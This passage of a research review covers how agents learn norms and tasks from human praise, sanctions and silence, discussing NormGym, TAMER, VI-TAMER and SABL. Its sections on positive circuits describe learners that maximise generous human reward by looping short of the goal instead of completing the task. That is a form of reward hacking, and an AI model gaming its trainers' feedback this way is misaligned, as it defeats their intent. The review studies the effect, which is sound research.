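The added rule led to extra sanctions for eating the teal berry, which gave a learner no information about whether the pink berry is poisonous. The rule still helped because the punishers were also learning, and violations had been too infrequent to give them much practice.

People in a cafeteria already know how to scold. If a designer tried to copy the result by having them scold a robot for harmless things, this would add penalties without making anyone better at enforcement, and the robot might just learn to stay away from the cafeteria. The experiment is therefore evidence about sparse feedback where the teachers are learning along with the learner, as they would be in a society of artificial agents.

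Silly rules may also help an observer judge whether a group still enforces its important rules. In *Silly Rules*, the 2019 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield that the term comes from, simulated agents have to make this judgment about their own group. Serious violations are too rare to give them much evidence. If the group also punishes trivial violations, agents get frequent evidence that enforcement works, and groups with silly rules that impose little burden are more stable when confidence in enforcement drops. A robot among people could benefit in the same way. If readers in a library hush every whisper, they would probably object to shouting too, and the robot can learn this without anyone shouting.

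Köster and colleagues decided in advance which berries were taboo, so their experiment cannot show where such rules come from. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) addresses that question theoretically by deriving norms from correlated equilibria, in which everyone acts on a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring it.

### Language models as newcomers

Both simulations train whole societies from scratch. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a single newcomer into a community that already enforces a norm. The newcomer is a large language model, and the other members, roughly six to ten of them, follow scripts. The 50 norms are all arbitrary, such as a ban on a particular exit or a rule that queues must zigzag. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red cross visible to everyone appears on the offender.

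The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, then has to complete errands without breaking it. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, did both in 55.3 per cent of episodes, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7 per cent, so most of the difficulty lay in learning the norm. People reached 88 per cent, but this figure uses the best performance on each norm, so it overstates how well the average participant did.

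The models made poor use of the public record. Their stated beliefs about the norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, it saw 173 moves break this supposed rule and go unsanctioned, but it dropped the belief only when one of its own moves was penalized.

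In this community the environment sanctioned every violation, so the lack of a sanction proved that a move was allowed. The model therefore had better grounds for learning from silence than any robot among people would have, but it still didn't learn from it. The set-up may partly explain this. The model kept a lasting list of violations but saw only the last ten steps of everything else, so it soon could no longer see earlier acceptable moves. Even so, about 30 of the 173 moves would have been visible at any time.

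Training helped a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge the actions of others, and its success on new norms rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent. The model still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others. A shared log of sanctions helps with sparse feedback only if the learner uses it. The classifier norm model always does, because its classifier is trained on the log, but a language model with the same log in its prompt may not act on it until it is sanctioned itself.

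### When people do the punishing

The designers of all these simulations made sure that punishment would occur. Köster and colleagues gave their agents 15 points for punishing, Vinitsky and colleagues built in a motive to punish, and Li and colleagues made punishment automatic. People, however, often have reasons not to punish. In a laboratory experiment, *Self-serving reward and punishment*, third parties watched one player treat another selfishly and could then punish the offender. In the 11 cases where punishing would have reduced their own earnings, nearly half declined. The proportion is rough because there were so few cases, but under the recording method used by Vinitsky and colleagues, every refusal would have counted as approval.

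People also punish for reasons that have little to do with the norm. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much enforcement is a reaction to the unfamiliar, which makes observers uncomfortable and therefore less friendly. It cites experiments in which people put in a good mood by an unrelated video punished less than angry people did. Pooling feedback from many people would average out their moods, which vary, but not a reaction that most of them share. A delivery robot is unfamiliar to nearly everyone it meets, so a log from a hundred cities could show with high statistical confidence that people disapprove of it for using the pavement at all.

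## Trainers who praise more than they punish

Unlike pedestrians who meet a delivery robot, people who train a program in an experiment have agreed to teach it. They tend to give it more praise than sanctions, even while it is doing badly. Such generous praise can lead a learner that maximises its return to avoid the goal its trainer has in mind.

### Teaching a robot to bake a cake

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The participants could teach it only by dragging the mouse up for praise or down for a sanction, and the program received each response as a number between −1 and 1. The program was an ordinary reinforcement learner with a discount factor of 0.75. It also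 received an automatic −1 for disasters that ended the attempt, such as putting the eggs in the oven.

All but one of the participants taught Sophie the task. On average, 69.8 per cent of their responses were praise. Some of this could reflect progress, since a robot earns more praise as it learns to bake. But Knox and Stone report that 16 of the 18 participants already praised more than they punished in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly.

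Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. The participants may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a person, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on sanctions because Sophie seemed to ignore them. This kind of learner shows no immediate reaction to a "bad". The feedback only lowers a stored number, which may change what Sophie does the next time it is in the same situation.

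Later versions of the game addressed both possibilities. In one, Sophie responded to a sanction by undoing its last action where it could, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. According to CogSci Summaries, which covers a 2008 paper by Thomaz and Breazeal, this helped participants feel that Sophie was not ignoring their sanctions, and Sophie learned faster. Undoing a mistake also lets Sophie try something else immediately from the same situation, though some actions, such as adding eggs to a batter, cannot be undone. The undo rule treats a sanction as more than the negative of praise. *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, bases this approach on the finding that people use praise and sanctions differently.

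In another version, participants could aim a reward at the robot itself instead of at the kitchen in general, and the amounts of praise and sanctions evened out. Some of the extra praise therefore seems to have been encouragement that participants had no other way to give.

The participants also used praise to point out objects. In the original game, they could click on an object to show that their feedback was about it, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. This praise makes no sense as a judgment of anything Sophie had done, so it must have meant "use this next", but the program credited it to Sophie's last action. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a redesigned TAMER that accepts feedback on what a robot is about to do, so that a trainer can object before the robot acts.

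Feedback was not sparse in the kitchen. Participants gave an average of 0.77 responses per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire of responding. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised that it was working. A reinforcement learner benefits more from early rewards than from late ones, so the feedback would have been more useful if it had been most frequent at the start.

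### Praise for robots that fail

Other trainers have been at least as generous with praise. Knox and Stone added up the responses of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in earlier studies, 27 of them at Tetris and 19 at driving a simulated car up a hill. Of these trainers, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game, and many of those averaged less than one, but their trainers still praised them more than they punished them.

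In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to move a soft toy, and pressed one key for praise and another for a sanction. Because these were recordings, the robot could neither improve nor appear to ignore anyone. Each person saw two successes and two failures from a robot with a plain face on its screen, and the same mix from one with a cute face. The plain robot received an average of 1.71 positive responses for every negative one, and the cute robot received 2.65. The difference between the faces could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

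The figure for the plain robot is more interesting, because half of its recordings showed failures and nobody had reason to think that sanctions didn't work. But it probably overstates the bias toward praise. If one person praises twice as often as she punishes and another does the opposite, their ratios of praise to punishment average 1.25, even though together they may have given equal amounts of each. A failed attempt can also include many well-executed movements that deserve praise.

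This is compatible with the claim by Malle and colleagues that people rarely praise each other for complying with a norm. People expect a stranger to stand in line, but a trainer can't assume that a beginner will take a correct step.

### Adding a planner to TAMER

Knox and Stone studied how this generosity affects a learner. In their main experiments, people pressed one key for +1 and another for −1, and could press repeatedly for emphasis. TAMER's prediction of the human reward for action a in state s, written R̂(s, a), starts at zero everywhere. Praise in one cell of a maze also slightly raises the predictions for neighbouring cells.

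The planner in VI-TAMER uses value iteration, a method that works out how much predicted reward the robot can collect from each state onwards. It repeatedly applies the update

V(s) ← maxₐ [R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The value of a cell thus depends on the value of the cells next to it, and after enough repetitions a reward near the exit raises the value of cells far from it. The robot then takes the action with the largest total in the brackets. With γ = 0 the second term disappears and VI-TAMER behaves like TAMER.

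The maze has 30 cells, and the shortest route from the start to the goal takes 19 steps of about 800 milliseconds each. VI-TAMER updates every cell about 40 times per step, which keeps its plan close to the best one for the feedback received so far. If the robot still misses the goal, the cause is what it is maximising, not poor planning. Knox and Stone told the trainers, who were online workers, to teach the robot "to find the water as fast as possible" and let them use the two keys however they liked.

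Their other task was "mountain car", in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Here they recruited no new trainers and used reward models learned from the 19 earlier ones. There were six experiments in all:

| Task | Does reaching the goal end the task? | What varied | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Yes | Discount factor | 19, from earlier records |
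| Maze | Yes | Discount factor | 42 |
| Maze | No | Discount factor | 107 |
| Maze | Both versions | Planner that favours nearby cells, or full planner | 59 |
| Mountain car | No | Discount factor | The same 19 |
| Maze with a pit | Both versions | Planner that favours nearby cells, or full planner | 59 |

### Why the robot stops short of the water

Suppose the robot stands one step from the water. If it steps forward, it receives +1 and the episode ends, so no later reward counts. If it steps back, the trainer gives a mild −0.5, and when it steps forward again she gives +1. A robot that goes back and forth for ever receives −0.5 + γ for each round trip, and each trip counts γ² times as much as the one before. Its return is

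(γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

For the five discount factors that Knox and Stone tested, this gives:

| Discount factor γ | Return from entering the water | Return from going back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

At discount factors of 0.9 and above, the robot earns more reward by never reaching the water. Knox and Stone call a loop like this, whose total reward is positive, a positive circuit. At γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to give about 25 for entering the water to match what the robot earns by looping, and at γ = 1 no reward would be large enough. If she punished the step back as strongly as she praised the step forward, the rewards for a round trip would add up to zero, and the robot would earn more by entering the water at every discount factor.

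Researchers already knew of such loops from tasks with hand-written rewards. In 2012, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* linked them to the generosity of human trainers, and its mountain-car results fit that explanation. With γ = 0.99, learners using 18 of the 19 reward models failed to reach the hilltop within the 400-step limit, and with γ = 1 all 19 failed. Yet all 19 collected more predicted human reward, which they were programmed to maximize, per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. With γ = 1, many drove well at first and failed only later, as they learned more about where the reward was. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each was driving in a circuit.

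The trainers whose feedback was used to build these models had been training a short-sighted learner, and they might have responded differently to one that looked ahead. The maze experiment removed this doubt by having each person train a robot that used the discount factor being tested. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), even with only seven to ten trainers per setting, but γ = 0.7 did not differ significantly from γ = 0.

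At each discount factor, every robot that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to sanctions than any robot that did. A trainer whose robot was failing would be unlikely to guess that she was praising it too much.

Knox and Stone then searched the trained reward models for loops and found at least one positive circuit in 35 of the 42 (83 per cent). However, they give this figure as 86.6 per cent earlier in the same paper and as 66.7 per cent in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. The count of 35 is the most trustworthy because it matches their breakdown of the seven trainers without a circuit: one at γ = 0.7 and two at each higher setting.

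The trainers did adapt their feedback. With γ = 0, all of them gave more praise than sanctions, but at 0.99 and 1 most gave more sanctions. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked". The bias towards praise is therefore partly a response to how the learner behaves, so a designer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Adapting didn't always solve the problem. About half of the trainers who gave more sanctions than praise still left a positive circuit somewhere in the maze. To avoid one, a trainer has to keep the total for every possible loop at zero or below, including loops the robot has not yet tried.

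### What a constant does to a task

One way to picture a generous trainer is as an even-handed one who adds a constant c to every response. If an episode lasts T steps and there is no discounting, its return changes from G to

G′ = (r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = G + cT

With c = 0.5, the direct route of 19 steps gains 9.5, while a detour of 100 steps gains 50. A positive constant thus favours long episodes, and a negative one favours short episodes. Discounting weakens this effect but does not remove it, because an episode of T steps then gains c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which still grows in magnitude with T.

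A constant c added to every reward is harmless in an endless task with γ below 1, because it raises every policy's return equally. It is also harmless when γ = 0, because it raises the immediate reward of every available action by c, which leaves the best action unchanged.

A trainer who mostly punishes creates the reverse problem. Suppose she gives −1 for every step, the goal is 10 steps away, and a pit 2 steps away ends the episode with an extra penalty of 5. Without discounting, walking to the goal returns −10 and falling into the pit returns −2 − 5 = −7, so the robot does best by ending the episode as soon as it can. The goal becomes the better choice only if the extra penalty exceeds 8.

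The next table compares this trainer with one who gives +1 for every step. In the continuing version, the robot returns to the start after reaching the goal or falling into the pit, and γ is 0.99.

| Reward per step | Version | Walk to the goal | Fall into the pit | Wander for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Episodic | −10 | −7 | Unlimited loss |
| +1 | Episodic | 10 | −3 | Unlimited gain |
| −1 | Continuing | −100 | −349 | −100 |
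| +1 | Continuing | 100 | −149 | 100 |

In the episodic version, the robot goes to the goal only if the trainer's reward per step is between −0.625 and 0. If she is harsher, it chooses the pit, and if she is kinder, it wanders. A larger penalty for the pit extends this range downwards, but no finite penalty or bonus stops the robot from wandering when the reward per step is positive, because wandering then has an unlimited return.

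In the continuing version, walking to the goal scores 249 more than falling into the pit, whichever tone the trainer uses. But it only ties with wandering, because a reward that is the same for every step gives no information about where the goal is. The trainer still has to praise the goal, or the steps towards it, more than anything else.

In a maze with no pit, a trainer can succeed by punishing everything, because the robot can stop the penalties only by reaching the water. A designer could convert all human reward to negative numbers, but Knox and Stone reject this because it requires knowing in advance that every way of ending the task is a success. A car driving to a destination, for example, can also end the task by crashing, which is often quicker than arriving.

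### The price of short-sighted learning

Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for current applications. Many designers had already chosen a lower discount factor, γ, without explaining why. When a programmer writes the rewards, γ is rarely below 0.9. In earlier projects with human reward it was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, and TAMER used 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for about 13 per cent of its value.

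The drawback of setting γ = 0 is that the trainer has to micromanage. If she praises the robot only for arriving, it learns nothing about how to get there.

Short-sighted learning also doesn't protect against a trainer who praises the wrong action. Generous praise overall raises the predictions for all actions together, but praise for a bad action can give that action the highest prediction. Eggers and colleagues tried to correct for this with a version of TAMER that scores the trainer. If a trainer keeps praising poor moves, the program starts randomly turning some of her praise into sanctions, and does so more often if she continues.

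In tests on a small grid game with holes and a monster, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18 in ten episodes when two thirds of the feedback was positive. The modified version did better but never got above zero. However, it decides whether praise is deserved by looking up the game's own reward for the action. The robot could learn directly from that reward, and the program has no way to score trainers who are teaching because nobody has written one.

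### Making the task continue

The other correction is to have the learner treat reaching the goal as a move back to the start, so that the next attempt counts towards the same return. The trainer can still see the attempts as separate. Reaching the water no longer cuts the robot off from further praise, and the constant in the trainer's feedback becomes harmless as long as γ is below 1.

Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. The robots now did about equally well at discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and the share that reached the water five times was highest at 0.99. More praise no longer went with failure, and at the three lowest discount factors, robots that received a higher ratio of praise to sanctions did better, as one would naively expect.

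Looking ahead also let the robots learn something about the goal. Knox and Stone tested the successful robots with the best route blocked two cells below the water. Of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99, nine found another way within 100 steps. Only one of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, and none did at 0.7 or 0. In a separate test, the robots started from ten cells off the best route, and 18 of the 19 trained at 0.99 reached the water from all ten.

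The robots trained at different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze, which could explain some of the gap in the test with ten starting cells. Even so, the blocked-route test is still a good example of what robots lose through short-sighted learning. More than half of the robots trained at 0.99 failed this test too, so looking ahead did not reliably teach them the goal either.

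### When the planner cannot look everywhere

VI-TAMER has an accurate model of where every action leads and can recalculate the value of all 30 cells many times between steps. A robot in a house has far too many possible states for that. Practical learning methods therefore mostly update the values of states that the robot can reach soon. Knox and Stone call this local bias and tested it with a variant of VI-TAMER that plans only by simulating trajectories of up to 40 steps from the current cell.

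With γ = 0.99 and a continuing task, the variant took 272 steps on average to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER. It also completed all ten trips much less often (p = 0.0001).

Generous praise probably caused this too. The rule that a constant does no harm in a continuing task assumes that the constant reaches every state. Here praise raises the value of the cells around the robot, while cells that the planner has not updated keep their starting value of zero. The robot therefore keeps returning to familiar cells because they look better than unknown ones. It never gets near the water, so the trainer has no chance to praise the steps that lead there. Knox and Stone's maps of the learned values fit this account, since many distant cells had received no updates.

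A designer could start all predictions at a high value so that unknown cells look attractive, but the robot would then explore widely against its trainer's wishes. It would seem incapable of learning, and the trainer might well give up on it. A milder version would start predictions at an estimate of the trainer's average reward, which would give unknown cells roughly the same bonus as familiar ones. Knox and Stone suggested this milder version but did not test it.

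With the locally biased planner, continuing tasks had no clear advantage over episodic ones in the maze. They may have made relapses less common. Of the robots that completed a perfect run early on, four of 11 later relapsed in the continuing version and seven of nine in the episodic one, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The result was clearer in mountain car, where the learning method is also locally biased. Making the task continuing improved performance at every discount factor (γ) from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99, but not enough to make far-sighted learning worthwhile. The best results came at γ = 0.7, where the car finished only 8.4 steps sooner than with γ = 0, and that difference was not significant. Performance fell steadily above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

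The last experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water, and kept γ at 0.99. Trainers could no longer rely on punishing everything, since falling into the pit would also stop the penalties. With the full planner, the continuing version beat the episodic one on all three of Knox and Stone's measures: the share of robots that reached the water ten times, the number of trips they completed, and the time to the first arrival. With the locally biased planner, the two versions again showed no clear difference. Contrary to Knox and Stone's prediction, the pit did not widen the gap between the two versions.

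In the episodic version, robots with the locally biased planner reached the water ten times more often than those with the full planner (p = 0.0365), although the evidence from the other two measures was weaker. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less able to find the positive circuits its trainers had left. If they are right, giving these struggling robots a better planner would have made them worse at the task.

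## Reading silence as feedback

Knox and Stone's learners either counted a trainer's silence as zero or skipped it, so they learned nothing from it. But silence after a move probably means the move was bad if the trainer praises nearly every good one, and good if she only ever criticizes. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied which of these habits people have in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, and built a learner that takes them into account.

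When silence is recorded as a reward of zero, its meaning still depends on the trainer. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues ask whether a learner that receives zero should keep its current behavior, because it avoided a −1, or try something else, because it might have received +1.

### Teaching a dog to chase rats

Participants saw a cartoon dog in the middle of a field. Every two seconds a rat came in from one of 12 places along the edges, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. If it ran towards the rat's side, the rat fled. The participants could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they ended the session when they thought the dog had learned the task or never would. The dog's moves didn't affect where the next rat appeared, so each response concerned a single move. The dog didn't know how the 12 places related to each other, so it had to learn what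 to do for each one separately.

Loftin and colleagues sorted the training sessions into four strategies, according to whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves and to more than half of the wrong ones:

| Strategy | After a correct move | After a wrong move | Sessions with volunteers | Sessions with paid online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually praise | Usually a sanction | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
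| Reward-focused | Usually praise | Usually silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually a sanction | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Only ten of these 746 sessions were punishment-focused, which is further evidence that people who have agreed to teach do not mainly object. The two groups otherwise differ greatly, probably in large part because of how they were recruited. Some of the 105 volunteers came from online dog-training communities, and dog trainers commonly give treats for good behaviour and withhold them for bad. In the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use the reward-focused strategy, and the relationship was statistically significant. In the second study, only four participants had no such experience. The 55 per cent figure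 is therefore a poor estimate of what most people would do.

The workers' figures are biased too, because they include only sessions in which the dog learned at least half of the task, which excludes many people who hardly responded. The workers also earned a 25-cent bonus if the dog reached 90 per cent accuracy, so they had a reason to respond often.

Loftin and colleagues expected people to be more reluctant to punish a dog than a machine, so for some workers they replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow. The reward-focused share was 14 per cent for the dog, 10 for the robot, 9 for the snake and 12 for the arrow. The differences they tested were not significant. In another version the dog cried out when punished, and the share rose to 24 per cent, though that could also be chance. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such details influenced the workers' strategies, but their tests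 do not support this.

### What a silence is worth

Their learning method is called strategy-aware Bayesian learning, or SABL, and they first described it in 2014. It relies on a trainer model with three numbers:

- e is the probability that the trainer misjudges a move, taking a correct one for wrong or the reverse.
- m₊ is the probability that she withholds praise from a move she considers correct.
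- m₋ is the probability that she withholds a sanction from a move she considers wrong.

After a correct move, silence can come about in two ways. The trainer may recognise the move as correct, with probability 1 − e, and withhold praise. Or she may mistake it for wrong, with probability e, and withhold the sanction. Adding the two gives

P(silence given correct) = (1 − e)m₊ + e·m₋

After a wrong move the roles of e and 1 − e are reversed:

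P(silence given incorrect) = e·m₊ + (1 − e)m₋

The difference between the two is (1 − 2e)(m₊ − m₋). If the trainer judges correctly more than half the time and withholds praise more often than sanctions, silence is evidence in favor of a move. If she withholds both equally often, silence carries no information.

A trainer who mostly punishes might have e = 0.05, m₊ = 0.9 and m₋ = 0.2. She would then be silent after 86.5 per cent of correct moves (0.855 + 0.01) and 23.5 per cent of wrong ones (0.045 + 0.19), so silence is about 3.7 times as likely after a correct move as after a wrong one.

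The trainer's praise is (1 − e)/e = 19 times as likely after a correct move as after a wrong one, and her sanctions are 19 times as likely after a wrong move as after a correct one. m₊ and m₋ cancel out of these ratios, so a learner with the wrong values for them will still interpret her praise and sanctions correctly and will misread only her silences.

For each place a rat can come from, SABL starts by giving each of the four directions a probability of 25 per cent. When a rat appears, the dog runs in the direction with the highest probability. SABL then multiplies each direction's probability by how likely the trainer's response would be if that direction were correct, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the trainer responds more than once to the same move, SABL uses only the last response, so the trainer can correct a mistake.

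Suppose the dog runs left and this trainer says nothing. The probability that left is correct rises from 25 to 55 per cent, and a second silence after the same move raises it to 82 per cent. Praise would have raised it from 25 to 86 per cent in one step. With a trainer who mostly praises (m₊ = 0.1 and m₋ = 0.9), silence is about six times as likely after a wrong move as after a right one. One silence would then cut the probability that left is correct from 25 to 5 per cent, and the dog would try another direction next time.

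Silence can be informative even when the trainer falls in the "balanced" row of the table. For example, a trainer who responds to 95 per cent of the moves she considers correct and 55 per cent of those she considers wrong belongs in that row, but she is nine times as likely to stay silent after a wrong move as after a correct one.

### A trainer who looks away

The calculation assumes that the trainer sees every move. Suppose instead that the trainer who mostly punishes watches only 20 per cent of the time, at random, and is silent whenever she isn't watching. This is again an illustration, not a measurement. The two probabilities become

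P(silence given correct) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.865 = 0.973

P(silence given incorrect) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.235 = 0.847

The ratio falls from 3.7 to about 1.15, so the dog would need nine or ten of these silences to learn as much as from one silence by an attentive trainer.

A dog that wrongly assumes its trainer is always watching becomes more and more certain that a wrong move is right. When it makes the wrong move, it meets with between five and six silences for every sanction. If it counts each silence as 3.7 to 1 evidence in favour of the move, five silences multiply the odds by about 675, while the sanction divides them by only 19. The agents in the simulated societies also assumed that the punisher was always watching, since they recorded every unused opportunity to punish as approval.

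SABL can represent random inattention without a new parameter. A trainer who watches a fifth of the time produces the same responses as one who always watches but withholds 98 per cent of her praise and 84 per cent of her sanctions. A learner that assumes those rates would draw the right conclusions, but slowly.

However, real inattention tends to come in long stretches. If the trainer leaves the room for ten minutes, 300 rats appear, or about 25 from each place. If each silence favours whatever the dog was doing by 1.15 to 1, 25 silences favour it by about 32 to 1, which is stronger evidence than one word of praise. SABL treats the silences as 25 separate pieces of evidence, although they all have the same cause. Some people also never respond, a problem that also arises with users of chat systems.

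### Estimating the trainer's habits

A designer seldom knows m₊ and m₋ in advance. A version of the method called I-SABL infers them during training, using what the learner already knows about the task.

Suppose praise has already established the right direction at four of the 12 places. At those places, the trainer has praised 18 of the dog's 20 correct moves and punished two of its 20 wrong ones. She evidently stays silent after about a tenth of correct moves and nine tenths of wrong ones. If the dog then runs up at a fifth place and she says nothing, up is probably wrong.

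I-SABL has to estimate the policy and the habits together, because each helps to determine the other. It does this with expectation maximisation, a standard method for problems with unknown quantities of two kinds:

1. It starts with a random policy, which assigns one direction to each place.
2. Treating this policy as correct, it considers every combination of m₊ and m₋ between 0 and 1 and weights each by how well it explains all the responses so far.
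3. Using these weights, it gives every direction at every place a score and picks the direction with the highest one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

Up to a common factor, the score in step 3 is

score = a × (praises − sanctions) + b × silences

Here a is the logarithm of (1 − e)/e, and b is the weighted average of the logarithm of P(silence given correct) / P(silence given incorrect). With e = 0.05, a is 2.94. If the learner puts all its weight on m₊ = 0.1 and m₋ = 0.9, b is −1.82, so silence counts against an action, and two silences outweigh one word of praise. For a trainer who mostly punishes, b is positive, so silence counts in the action's favor.

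The method needs some explicit feedback to get started. A trainer who never responds could be withholding praise from a dog that gets everything right or withholding sanctions from one that gets everything wrong, and the record would be the same in both cases.

### Results with people

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that treated feedback as numbers. One skipped silences, as TAMER does, and the other counted them as zero. SABL learned the right direction for all 12 places in 53 per cent of sessions, against 17 per cent for the first and 19 per cent for the second.

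This result is not evidence for reading silence, because Loftin and colleagues had set m₊ and m₋ to the same value, which makes silence uninformative. SABL's advantage must have come from how it handled praise and sanctions. For example, it used only the last response to each move, while the other algorithms added up all of them. The study didn't test which difference mattered.

The second volunteer study is the better test, because it compared I-SABL with the version of SABL that ignores silence. I-SABL learned all 12 places in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent (p < 0.01). I-SABL also needed significantly fewer moves to learn all 12. The two took about equally long to learn half or three quarters of the places, which makes sense if I-SABL has to collect explicit feedback before it can interpret silences.

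SABL did much better in the first study than in the second, which had a larger share of dog trainers. Loftin and colleagues attribute the slower learning in the second study to the dog trainers, who tended to leave mistakes without a response. These trainers' silences are the most informative, so I-SABL would probably gain less with the paid workers, most of whom responded to nearly everything. Loftin and colleagues did not compare I-SABL directly with the two numerical learners.

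### Results with simulated trainers

Loftin and colleagues also tested the methods on a 15-by-15 grid, where the learner had to work out which of 48 goals a simulated trainer had in mind and which of two kinds of obstacle, if any, she wanted it to avoid. That makes 192 possible policies. The simulated trainers withheld either 10 or 90 per cent of their praise and of their sanctions, depending on their strategy. The table gives the average number of steps each learner took to identify the right policy:

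| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, ignoring silence | SABL, expecting mostly praise | SABL, expecting mostly sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

With a one-sided trainer, I-SABL needed less than half as many steps as the learner that ignored silence, and with a balanced trainer it did no worse. When the trainer mostly punished, I-SABL also needed fewer explicit responses, about 15 on average compared with 37. Such a trainer responds less often as the learner improves, but I-SABL can treat the growing silence as evidence that it is acting correctly.

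These trainers were easier to learn from than people because they watched every step and generated their responses from the same model that the learners used to interpret them.

### Silence in Pac-Man

An experiment with a different method suggests that silence can seem more favourable than it is. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people judged recorded games of Pac-Man by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they were silent 30 per cent of the time. A learner that treated these silences as "good" did better than one that treated them as "bad".

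Cederborg and colleagues then told half the teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Reading silence as "good" still worked better, even with the teachers who had been told it meant "bad".

People may have a strong habit of staying silent when they are satisfied. But the learner may also have benefited from copying competent play, whatever the teachers meant by their silence. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, and their moves were much better than random ones. Labelling every move good, without any teacher, was more useful than labelling every move bad. If the recorded player had been clumsy, treating silence as approval could have done harm.

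In this experiment, it didn't help to tell teachers how the learner would interpret silence, though this might seem simpler than inferring their habits. When teachers heard that silence meant "good", the learner's average score on one board fell from 413 to 371, not far above the 354 it reached without a teacher. When they heard that it meant "bad", the score hardly changed.

### When the trainer model is wrong

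The failures in the table of simulated trainers occurred when SABL assumed the opposite of the trainer's strategy. If a trainer mostly praises correct actions and stays silent after mistakes, a learner that assumes mostly sanctions will interpret that silence as approval.

A model of a trainer's habits can also become wrong when the trainer changes strategy. In the first volunteer study, about 15 per cent of sessions changed strategy between the first half and the second, most often from reward-focused to balanced. One participant rewarded every correct move at first and only some of them once the dog had improved, while ignoring mistakes throughout. Suppose such a trainer ends up praising one correct move in ten. A learner that still expects praise for nine correct moves in ten will count about nine silences against the move for every word of praise, and will give up the behaviour she was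 satisfied with. I-SABL can revise its estimate, but it fits one pair of habits to the whole session, so the early responses slow the revision.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how accurate a model of a person has to be when a learner infers a reward function from what the person does, such as how they steer a spacecraft. The learner assumes a rule for how people act given their goals, usually that they choose better actions more often, and picks the reward function that makes the observed actions most likely. The results do not cover praise and sanctions, so they apply to SABL only by analogy.

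Their first theorem shows that a learner can get a person's reward function badly wrong even when its model of her behaviour is almost right. For any task with continuous actions, such as turning a wheel by any angle, and any set of observations, they can construct a person who differs from the model by as little as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward function is more than half its largest possible value. Her behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions the learner observed. For example, a driver might be far more likely to turn the wheel by exactly 12.31 degrees than by 12.30 or 12.32. This hardly alters her driving as a whole, but the learner has only those exact actions to go on.

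Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice. A construction of this kind is also hard to make when the trainer can only praise, punish or stay silent, because there are no neighbouring responses to hide the change between.

Their second theorem gives a guarantee under stated assumptions. The observations must single out one reward function, and the probabilities of people's actions must be strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that an option that becomes less attractive as some reward rises does not become more attractive again as it rises further. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. Under these assumptions,

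expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

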